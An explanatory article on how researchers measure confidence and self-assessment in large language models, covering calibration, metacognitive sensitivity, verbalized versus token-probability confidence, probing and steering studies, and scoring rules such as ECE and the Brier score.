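# Measuring metacognition and self-assessment in AI systems

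## What does it mean to measure an AI system's self-assessment?

Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and using what one learns to guide what one does. For example, a student might notice that she hasn't absorbed a chapter and reread it before the exam. Psychologists have long studied this capacity by asking people how confident they are in their answers. Since about 2023, researchers have been asking the same question of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The practical reason is that a user who cannot check an answer needs some sign of whether to rely on it.

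Metacognition has no clear definition in research on LLMs, according to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026). Some researchers use the term for a model's evaluation of its own competence from its internal representations, while others use it for little more than getting a model to revise a draft. The findings also conflict, with some studies reporting something like metacognition in models and others finding that models' confidence judgements are far from adequate.

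TriviaQA, a public set of factual questions with short answers, includes the question "Which city does David Soul come from?" Suppose a language model correctly answers "Chicago" and, when asked how sure it is, outputs "80%". Whether that number is a self-assessment depends on how the model arrived at it.

### The answer and the judgement about the answer

"Chicago" is a type 1 judgement, which is about the world, and "80%" is a type 2 judgement, which is about the type 1 judgement. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) treats confidence as a probability that a person assigns to having been right. If confidence can only be high or low, a confident right answer counts as a type 2 hit and a confident wrong answer as a type 2 false alarm. A model can do badly at one kind of judgement and well at the other. For example, a model that answered "Los Angeles" with 20% confidence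 would have got the question wrong but judged its own answer rather well.

One answer cannot show whether a stated confidence of 80% was accurate, because a single correct answer is compatible with any confidence above zero. Over many questions, an experimenter can check whether about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right (calibration) and whether the system gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones (metacognitive sensitivity). A single rating of one's own ability on a scale of 1 to 10 is not enough because, as Fleming and Lau point out, it cannot separate a general tendency to rate oneself highly from a failure to notice particular mistakes.

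How the model is questioned also matters. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question, four answer options and its own earlier answer, and has it choose among ten classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". An 80% falls on the border between "Very good chance" and "Highly likely". In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) instead put the factual question in one conversation and ask in a separate one whether the model knows the answer, so that the model cannot simply endorse text it has just produced. But the second conversation then contains no particular answer to judge, and if the model answers "Chicago" on one run and "Los Angeles" on the next, it is unclear which answer the judgement refers to.

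### Monitoring and control

The standard framework comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), who divided cognitive processes into an object-level and a meta-level. The object-level performs the task, such as recalling the name of a city. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the meta-level's influence on the object-level. Koriat (2000) describes monitoring as the subjective assessment of one's own knowledge, and control as the processes that presumably use the results of monitoring.

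In the example, the 80% is at most monitoring. Control would begin if the model used the number to decide what to do, for example by searching the web at 40% and answering directly at 80%, or by declining to answer below some level. A model might give well-ordered confidence ratings but not use them when choosing its next step, or it might decline exactly the right questions but give useless ratings when asked.

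Measuring a system's metacognition, or how it uses information about its own processing, does not settle whether the system is conscious, or whether there is anything it is like to be that system. This is true even in people. Fleming and Lau note that someone who vividly hallucinates a target will confidently report it and be wrong, and so will score badly on metacognitive sensitivity despite having a real experience.

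### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process. If the network assigned "Chicago" a probability of 0.6 when the model produced it, its token probability is 0.6. Developers first train the network to predict a vast body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and describes itself, including how readily it claims to be sure.

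The network produces the "80" in "80%" as tokens, the same way it produced "Chicago", and the 80% need not match the 0.6. Researchers use both numbers as measures of confidence, calling the 80% verbalized confidence and the 0.6 token-probability confidence.

A network's internal activations are the lists of numbers it computes at every token position in every layer, between the input text and the output probabilities. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as whether the answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers turn to activation steering, in which they add a chosen vector to the activations and see whether the output changes. If the vector changed the model's stated confidence from 80% to 30% while the question and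 answer stayed the same, this would show that the stated confidence depends on the model's internal state.

### Three routes to the same number

Imagine three machines, each of which answers "Chicago" and outputs "80%".

One machine works like a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. The machine compares the token probability of its answer with a threshold, and outputs "80%" above it and "40%" below. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry describes test-and-act feedback loops as monitoring the successive states of a system, so there is some basis for calling this monitoring. But the entry also lists Nelson and Narens's principle that the meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object-level. The machine has no such model, since nothing in it represents an answer or the possibility that the answer is wrong.

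Another machine has learned from training that questions about actors' home towns get correct answers about 80% of the time, and questions about medieval tax law far less often. It outputs 80% for David Soul's home town and would do the same for an actor it had never come across. The topic is a surface cue, a feature of the question that the machine can use to predict difficulty without monitoring itself. The question's length, its wording and the fame of the person it mentions could serve equally well.

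The remaining machine's confidence rating depends on what happened when it tried to answer this question. "Chicago" may have come from a strong association, or it may have been only slightly more likely than "Los Angeles". If the machine is asked in identical wording about two equally famous actors and has learned the home town of only one, its two confidence ratings will differ, whereas the table would give both actors the same 80%.

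### An operational definition that heuristics can satisfy

Psychologists cannot directly observe a person's awareness of their own knowledge, so they define metacognitive monitoring as the statistical correspondence between objective performance and subjective reports. Park and colleagues adopt this definition for language models but point out that heuristics can produce the correspondence without access to any internal state.

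The crudest such heuristic is to always claim to know, which works well for a model that is good at the task. Park and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 on TriviaQA and counted how often a model's yes or no to "do you know this?" matched whether it got the question right. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest match rate, 90.71%, but it answered 92.68% of the questions correctly, so it would have matched more often by always saying yes. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also have done better that way, since their match rates of 84.66% and 81.87% were below their accuracy. When Park and colleagues applied a score designed to discount a general tendency to say yes, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from first to last of the three.

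Correcting for that tendency does not stop a model from scoring well by using a table of topics to set its confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on an easy topic and gets 80 right, then answers 100 on a hard topic and gets 20 right. If it outputs "80%" for every easy question and "20%" for every hard one, its calibration is perfect. If we pick one correctly answered question and one wrongly answered question at random, the correct one has the higher confidence in 64% of such pairs, the two tie in 32%, and the wrong one is higher in 4%. Counting ties as half, the model scores 0.80 on a common measure of metacognitive sensitivity, where 0.5 is chance and Park and colleagues read anything above 0.7 as a moderate to high ability to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Yet within either topic, the model's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

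Fleming and Lau's treatment of these measures assumes that task difficulty stays roughly constant, so that variation in accuracy and confidence can come from noise inside the observer. Psychologists can keep difficulty roughly constant with a patch of moving dots, but trivia questions vary enormously in difficulty. The confidence task in *AwarenessBench* (2026), a recent test suite for language models, takes its 453 questions from two published sets. If one set is harder than the other, a model that recognises which set a question came from can use that to judge how confident to be.

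Misleading cues also affect people's judgments of themselves. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which people expected to remember words in a large font better than words in a small one, though font size made no meaningful difference to their recall. Ease of processing can mislead people in the same way. The remedy for both people and models is experimental control. For example, Park and colleagues taught models invented facts and then tested their self-knowledge on those facts, so the models could not rely on long familiarity with a topic.

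### First-order and second-order accounts

A confidence rating is a second-order behaviour, meaning a decision about another decision. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, warn against inferring the mechanism from the behaviour. A person can rate their confidence from information about the stimulus alone ("the picture was blurry") without representing their own decision. Whether a given rating involves such a representation is an empirical question.

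Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, make the alternatives exact. A patch of dots moves left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). The observer receives a noisy sample $X_{act}$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and answers "right" if the sample is above zero. On a first-order account, the processing that produces the answer also produces the confidence. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

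$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma=1$, a sample of 0.69 gives 80% confidence, and a sample of zero gives 50%, the minimum. Such an observer can be unsure, but it can never conclude that its answer was probably wrong, because evidence for that would have changed the answer.

On a second-order account, a further process evaluates the processing that produced the answer. It combines the answer with its own sample, $X_{conf}$, which correlates with $X_{act}$ to some degree. Suppose the two samples have independent noise with $\sigma=1$, the observer has answered "right", and $X_{conf}$ is $-1.5$. Based on $X_{conf}$ alone, the chance that "right" is correct is about 5%. But the answer is also evidence, because a decider with this much noise is correct 84% of the time. Including it raises the chance to 21%, so the observer still detects a probable error.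 If the correlation is perfect and the noise equal, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one.

Error detection is therefore evidence against the simplest first-order account, but it does not by itself establish the second-order account. Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate model in which new evidence arrives after the decision, and confidence can fall below one half in that model too.

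On a first-order account, a language model's 80% would be a readout of the token probabilities behind "Chicago". Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on TriviaQA, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Six indices computed from token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variance in the model's stated confidence, while activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38.0%. Steering at that line break shifted the stated confidence, but steering at the position from which the model generates its answer had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues favour a second-order account. Their main finding about the line break also held in a smaller Qwen model and, with some exceptions, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

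These results count against the thermostat more than against the table, since a topic-based estimate stored at the line break would also explain variance that token probabilities miss. Another result does count against a pure table. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped the line break from drawing on the answer's tokens, the model's confidence output changed in about 20% of cases, so the answer contributes something beyond the topic of the question.

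Some researchers do not require a second process. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) counts any internal signal that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers as monitoring, and by that standard the thermostat monitors itself. Park and colleagues want to exclude heuristics before calling a signal monitoring. Because these definitions differ, two papers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether models "have metacognition."

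### Privileged access

A system has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer cannot get as easily or as reliably. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, trace the idea to philosophical accounts in which a mind is directly present to itself, while others can learn about it only through the external world. Critics of those accounts hold that people work out their own mental states by applying to themselves the theory of mind they use to understand others.

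One way to test this idea is to ask whether an outsider who sees only the question can predict the model's success as well as the model's own 80% does. If so, the 80% gives no evidence of privileged access. The table fails this test because anyone can compile a table of hard topics. The thermostat might pass because its output depends on a token probability that a reader of the conversation never sees. An engineer with access to the probabilities could match it at once, so the result depends on what the observer can see. Whether a system passes is also a separate question from whether its self-assessment is first-order or second-order, since Fleming and Daw's second-order evaluator judges its own decisions by the same computation it would use on somebody else's.

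Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They do not require privileged access. Others add a condition on the amount of computation involved. The causal condition matters because human writing contains many statements of confidence, and a model can reproduce one without having the corresponding state. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do.

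## Should confidence be read from what a model says or from its token probabilities?

A model can write that it is 80% confident without any basis, just as it can falsely write that it read a poem aloud. Token probabilities don't depend on a written statement of confidence, because the network computes them whether or not anyone asks for one. But a token probability is the probability that a particular piece of text comes next, which is not the same as the probability that a claim is true. Researchers have several ways of getting a confidence number from a model, and these often give different numbers for the same answer.

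### One question, six numbers

This example uses the earlier question "Which city does David Soul come from?" and the answer "Chicago", with confidence values chosen only for illustration.

An experimenter measures answer-token probability by giving the model the question and reading the probability of the answer's token, here 0.6 for "Chicago". Some of the remaining 0.4 may belong to other wordings of the same answer. If 0.2 goes to "He", as the start of "He comes from Chicago", the model's total probability of answering Chicago is higher than 0.6. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) describes the same problem in machine translation, where a sentence has many good translations and a low probability may only mean that the probability was split among several acceptable words.

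Many answers have more than one token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given the prompt $x$, is the product

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\,p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token, $y_2$ is the second, and so on, and the network gives each token a probability based on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model writes "Chicago, Illinois" and the three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, the product is 0.16, although this answer is just as true as "Chicago". Researchers often correct for length by taking $p(y\mid x)^{1/T}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 0.55. This stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but the comma's 0.3 still lowers the score, even though it reflects how the model writes place names.

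Researchers also cannot count on having token probabilities, because providers can withhold them. Kumaran and colleagues write that most deployed models do not expose them, but Marashian and colleagues write that closed models frequently return them.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got round the wording problem by turning the judgement into a choice between two letters. The model first answers the question. A new prompt then repeats the question, gives "Chicago" as the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of the letter for "True":

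$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{(A)}\mid \text{question, proposed answer, options})$$

P(True) is not split among different phrasings of "Chicago". Adding five answers that the model gave to the same question on separate runs to the prompt improved scores on short-answer tasks. However, P(True) reflects the model's judgement of a claim, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model usually has no explicit way to tell its own earlier text from somebody else's. A model could therefore score well on P(True) by being good at checking facts, without using any information about how it arrived at "Chicago".

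P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", does without a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues attached an extra output to the network and trained it to give the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. For each training question they sampled 30 answers and counted the right ones. If 20 of the 30 answers about David Soul were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The average loss on this question is

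$$-\tfrac{20}{30}\ln p-\tfrac{10}{30}\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=2/3$, so training pushes the extra output towards 0.67. For a new question, the experimenter reads the score at the question's last token, before the model has answered anything.

On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) in a model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the pairwise measure of metacognitive sensitivity from the topic-table example, here the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher score than one it usually can't. After training on trivia alone, the same model's AUROC was only 0.606 on a story-completion test, where it gave nearly every item a low score. An output that learns to predict success from the question could easily end up working like the topic table, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that it might be learning how hard questions are in general.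 P(IK) can also be high because the model is likely to guess correctly. They credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, where random guessing would give a P(IK) of about 0.75.

To measure verbalized confidence, the experimenter asks the model to state how confident it is. One common prompt requests the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct, and the model writes "Chicago" and "0.8". If the model instead chooses a verbal class such as "Highly likely", the experimenter converts it to a number, for instance the midpoint of the class's range. This method works for almost any question and any provider. But the experimenter normally sees only the number the model wrote, not how likely the alternatives were. For example, an output of "80" doesn't show that "80" had a probability of 0.40 and "50" had 0.35.

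The remaining method is to ask the same question $n$ times with random sampling and count how many of the answers $a_i$ match the answer $a$:

$$c(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

If 7 of 10 runs give "Chicago", the confidence is 0.7. The experimenter has to run the model ten times instead of once and needs a rule for what counts as a match, so that "Chicago, Illinois" agrees with "Chicago". Agreement also fails where a model has learned a falsehood thoroughly, because ten identical wrong answers give a confidence of 1. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample self-consistency in Google's small model Gemma 3 4B. That figure is questionable because the score appears to count how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires the answer key.

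### Why the early studies disagreed

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them before post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated, and a few worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and worked examples did not fix this. Ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to compare the options, which is easier than judging whether any one of them is right. P(True) also did poorly without worked examples, usually staying close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved its calibration and had less effect on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

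They also ran a quick test on a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards outputs people prefer. Its letter probabilities looked badly calibrated, which did not surprise them, because such training tends to pile probability onto whatever earns the most reward. They largely fixed this by raising the temperature $\tau$, a number that divides the network's raw scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities:

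$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

At $\tau=2.5$, the value that worked on all three of their tests, a split of 99% to 1% between two options becomes 86% to 14%. This doesn't change which option is likelier, so the training seems to have distorted the scale of the probabilities more than their order.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reconstructs what three studies that shaped this debate compared. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained a model to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, and compared this with the probability of the model's answer and the probability of "True" after a true-or-false question. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) studied models trained with human feedback and concluded that their stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities.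 *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure "probability" in different ways. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they estimated the probability of an answer by sampling ten answers and counting. They found that stated confidence did better than this sampling measure, but could not test it against the probability of the answer's tokens. Xiong and colleagues also used sampling, typically with five answers, and found that sampling did better than stated confidence. But their prompt asked for reasoning and a confidence rating along with the answer, whereas the prompt for the ten samples in the Tian study apparently asked only for an answer. Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of a single letter,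 in models that mostly had no post-training to distort it. The papers' conclusions are therefore about different quantities from different kinds of model.

### The same answers under different prompts

Kim and Kang tested how much such choices matter on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3. Each model answered roughly a thousand questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, the science questions of SciQ, TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions) and four subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Each model gave its answer and a stated probability together. Kim and Kang then computed the length-normalized token probability of that same answer after several different prompts, keeping the answer, its stated probability and its grade fixed.

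The table gives averages over the 20 pairings. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Signal, for the same answers | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the question, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
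| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

In the same data, stated confidence appears to separate right from wrong answers better than token probabilities when those probabilities are read after the bare question, but worse when they are read after the prompt that produced the answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the prompt must have changed how token probability ranks the answers. Kim and Kang found that token probability improved with this change in all 20 pairings.

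The ECE figures look stable only because two opposite errors have about the same average size. The mean token probability was usually too low after the bare question (0.149) and always too high after the prompt that produced the answer (0.732). Which prompt gives better calibration therefore depends on how often the model is right, so a good ECE can be partly accidental. The higher probabilities were better calibrated in eight of the ten pairings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the pairings with lower accuracy.

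Kim and Kang added the parts of the longer prompt one at a time and found that most of the effect came from an instruction to give only a short guess. With "Answer:" opening the reply, this instruction raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability as well had little effect on the ranking. Kim and Kang do not trace the shift to a single cause, but uncertainty about wording is a likely one. After a bare question, probability is split among openings such as "Chicago", "He" and "The", whereas asking for the shortest possible answer leaves mostly city names. Their multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When models answered with a letter, changing the prompt moved the AUROC gap between the two signals by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters,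 but Kim and Kang did not test closed models or long answers.

Stated confidence can also depend on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers to rate, without saying who had written them. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of many answers, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct. The main form is also closer to what the models write themselves. Across all four question sets, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. On TriviaQA, when the correct answer appeared in its alternative form, they gave the wrong answer slightly more confidence. Part of what looks like a judgement of correctness may therefore be a response to familiar wording.

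### The scale matters as well

Models usually verbalize confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, which suggests more precision than they provide. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those questions. For every model, the three most common values made up at least 78% of the responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers on the scale.

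Dai and Wang tested whether models adapt to the rating scale by giving them unusual ones. On a scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% of each model's ratings were still multiples of five, and Qwen3-30B gave ratings well outside the range in 21% of its responses. On a scale from 60 ("no confidence") to 100, the ratings clustered near the top. On the ordinary scale, the two open models whose probabilities Dai and Wang inspected put more than 92% of the probability for the rating on multiples of five. Dai and Wang suggest that models produce these numbers so often because they are common in their training text.

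The ratings are still informative, since even on the ordinary scale the six models had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. But when a model gives the same rating to two thirds of its answers, the ratings can't be used to rank those answers against one another.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which improved their scores for every model. The evidence for this scale is weaker than the evidence that 0–100 is not neutral. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the shorter scale lowered ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 when the confidence groups had equal widths, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when they held equal numbers of answers, so most of the apparent gain in calibration depends on how the answers are grouped. Their other main evidence is metacognitive efficiency, a ratio whose task-performance part they also compute from the confidence ratings, which is not how psychologists define it.

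### Does the model keep the two signals apart?

Stated confidence appears to be more than token probability put into words, so choosing between the two is probably not just a matter of convenience. In Gemma 3 27B, the activations just after the answer explained substantial variance in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities did. Kumaran and colleagues also asked when the model forms its rating. It might work out the rating only when it has to give one, or it might compute the rating while answering, store it in the activations at the line break just after the answer, and retrieve it later.

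Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model stores its confidence rating at the line break by copying the line-break activations from one question into the processing of another. Activations from a question answered with low confidence lowered a high rating, even though the question and answer being rated stayed the same, and activations from a high-confidence question raised a low rating. Control swaps between questions with similar ratings produced no such directional shift. The effects appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the colon after which the model writes its rating, as one would expect if the rating is stored first and retrieved afterwards. This is probably not the only route, because the rating recovered only in part when the researchers corrupted the answer and restored just the line-break activations.

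A stored rating could still leave out much of the information a network has about its own accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For the first, the models answered questions with no mention of confidence, and the probe predicted how often each question was answered correctly in 50 attempts. For the second, the models rated their confidence on a question without answering it, and the probe predicted the rating. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they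 state their confidence.

The geometry supports a weaker conclusion than that. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two directions chosen at random also have a cosine near zero. The covariance between the two probes' readings is $w_1^{\top}\Sigma w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and it can be large even when the probes are at right angles. When Miao and Ungar instead found the confidence direction by subtracting average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine reached 0.26. Their accuracy probe also doesn't measure token probability, so the result does not show that a model encodes stated confidence and token probability separately. The experiments do give good evidence that the confidence direction has an effect. Steering along it in one direction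 lowered Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 56% to 35%, and steering in the opposite direction raised it to 95%.

Comparisons on the same items show that stated confidence can lose information available inside the model, and that the amount lost varies by model. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum ratings on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, and that its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. The entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on the last layer reached 0.805. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, the stated probability ranked forecasts as well as a probe did, both with an AUROC of about 0.76. The stated probabilities were less well calibrated, though, with an ECE of 0.093 against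 the probe's 0.044, and forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time. Probes have an advantage in these comparisons because they are trained on examples that researchers have already marked right or wrong.

In machine translation, Marashian and colleagues found little to no correlation between stated confidence and token-level certainty in Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B. The two signals were about equally good at finding translation errors, but both were weak. Two noisy signals can fail to correlate simply because of the noise, so the low correlation is weak evidence that each catches errors the other misses. The models also rated the translations in separate prompts that did not identify the translations as the models' own, so the ratings may have reflected ordinary proofreading rather than self-assessment.

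### Reasoning before the answer

Token probabilities become harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first. The final answer $a$ then depends on the reasoning text $r$ as well as on the question $q$, and the overall probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_r p(r\mid q)\,p(a\mid q,r)$$

Suppose that 7 out of 10 reasoning texts conclude that David Soul comes from Chicago and the other 3 conclude that he comes from Los Angeles. Once the text has named a city, the network may give that city a probability of 0.99 as the final answer. A single run then shows 0.99, whichever city it names, while the average probability of "Chicago" over all the runs is $0.7\times0.99+0.3\times0.01\approx0.70$. The model's uncertainty is mostly in which reasoning it writes, and hardly affects the probability of the answer token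 within a run. Repeated sampling can recover this uncertainty, but it requires many full runs. Another option is to average the token probabilities over the whole reasoning text, as Lyu and colleagues did in a 2024 study that Kim and Kang review, but that average also depends on the wording of every sentence.

The size of this effect in practice is unclear. Kim and Kang's tests excluded reasoning before the answer, and Kumaran and colleagues suppressed it in their main experiments. The closest evidence is about stated confidence. When Miao and Ungar had a model solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions fell to −0.63, meaning they were largely opposed. They call this reasoning contamination. However, in the comparison condition the model rated a question without solving it, so the two conditions also differ in whether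 there was an answer to rate. The models were also small and not trained to reason at length, so a current reasoning model might behave differently. A probe can at least avoid the problem of the last token. The one in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* gives a confidence estimate at any point in the reasoning, including before the model has settled on an answer.

### What a fair comparison has to report

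Model developers rarely publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found none in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Research papers do better but still omit details. Kim and Kang examined fifteen methods from twelve studies that compared stated confidence with some form of probability. For four of the methods, the paper did not fully specify the text that came before the measured probability, and for eight it did not link to any code.

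The stated confidence, the token probability and the mark for correctness all need to refer to the same answer. Some researchers might measure the token probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, since the reference answer is easy to obtain. In Kim and Kang's test, this substitution lowered the average token probability from 0.732 to 0.273 under the prompt that had produced the models' answers. It also raised the AUROC, because the reference answer adds information about what is correct.

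A study then has to give the full prompt that produced the answer and the full text after which it read the token probability, including the formatting that marks chat turns. It should also state where the answer begins, how it combined the probabilities of several tokens, and whether the model reasoned first. For stated confidence, readers need the exact scale and the distribution of the values the model gave, since an ECE from a model that nearly always writes 95 rests on very few distinct ratings. The rule for marking answers correct can also affect the comparison. When Kim and Kang accepted only exact matches, the calibration gap between the two signals changed by 0.181 if they read token probabilities after the bare question, but by only 0.005 if they read them after the prompt that produced the answer.

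No prompt gives a neutral token probability, so Kim and Kang suggest choosing one based on its intended use. If a system has to decide whether to give its own answer, the relevant token probability is the one under the prompt that produced that answer. A threshold or correction set under one prompt should be used only with that prompt. In all 20 pairings, a correction fitted to token probabilities under one prompt and applied under another did worse than a correction fitted under the prompt where it was applied.

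Finally, a study should report a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE, with uncertainty intervals for the difference between the signals. Kim and Kang's change of prompt reversed which signal had the higher AUROC in 13 of the 20 pairings, but the intervals were narrow enough to support the results both before and after the change in only 8 of those.

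## How can self-assessment be scored separately from task accuracy?

A study needs both a ranking measure and a calibration measure because the same system can do very well on one and very badly on the other. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe a participant who states 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the participant is severely overconfident about every error.

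Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 100% to its right answers and 99% to its wrong ones. Model A's ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check, but a user who knows that Model B's 99% ratings mark errors can find all 20.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and the type 2 curve

If confidence group $j$ holds $N_j$ of the $N$ answers, with an average confidence of $f_j$ and a proportion correct of $\bar c_j$, the expected calibration error is

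$$\text{ECE}=\sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,|f_j-\bar c_j|$$

Model A has one group, in which confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so its ECE is 0. Model B's confidence matches its accuracy on its 80 right answers but exceeds it by 0.99 on its 20 wrong ones, so its ECE is $0.2\times0.99=0.198$. Any model can get an ECE of 0 by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every answer.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

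$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i-c_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Model A scores $0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.16$, and Model B scores $0.2\times0.99^2\approx0.196$, so A comes out ahead again. Fleming and Lau give a decomposition that shows why:

$$\text{Brier}=\bar c(1-\bar c)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(f_j-\bar c_j)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(\bar c_j-\bar c)^2$$

Here $\bar c$ is overall accuracy. The first term depends only on accuracy and is 0.16 for both models. The second is a squared form of calibration error, which is 0 for A and 0.196 for B. The last term, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. It is 0 for A and 0.16 for B, which is the maximum at 80% accuracy but smaller than B's calibration term.

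Because of the first term, a Brier score can also improve without any change in self-assessment. A model that always states its average accuracy scores 0.25 if it is right half the time and 0.0475 if it is right 95% of the time.

A user with some examples marked right or wrong could correct Model B's scores by reading 99% as 0%, which would bring its Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't help Model A because it gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers.

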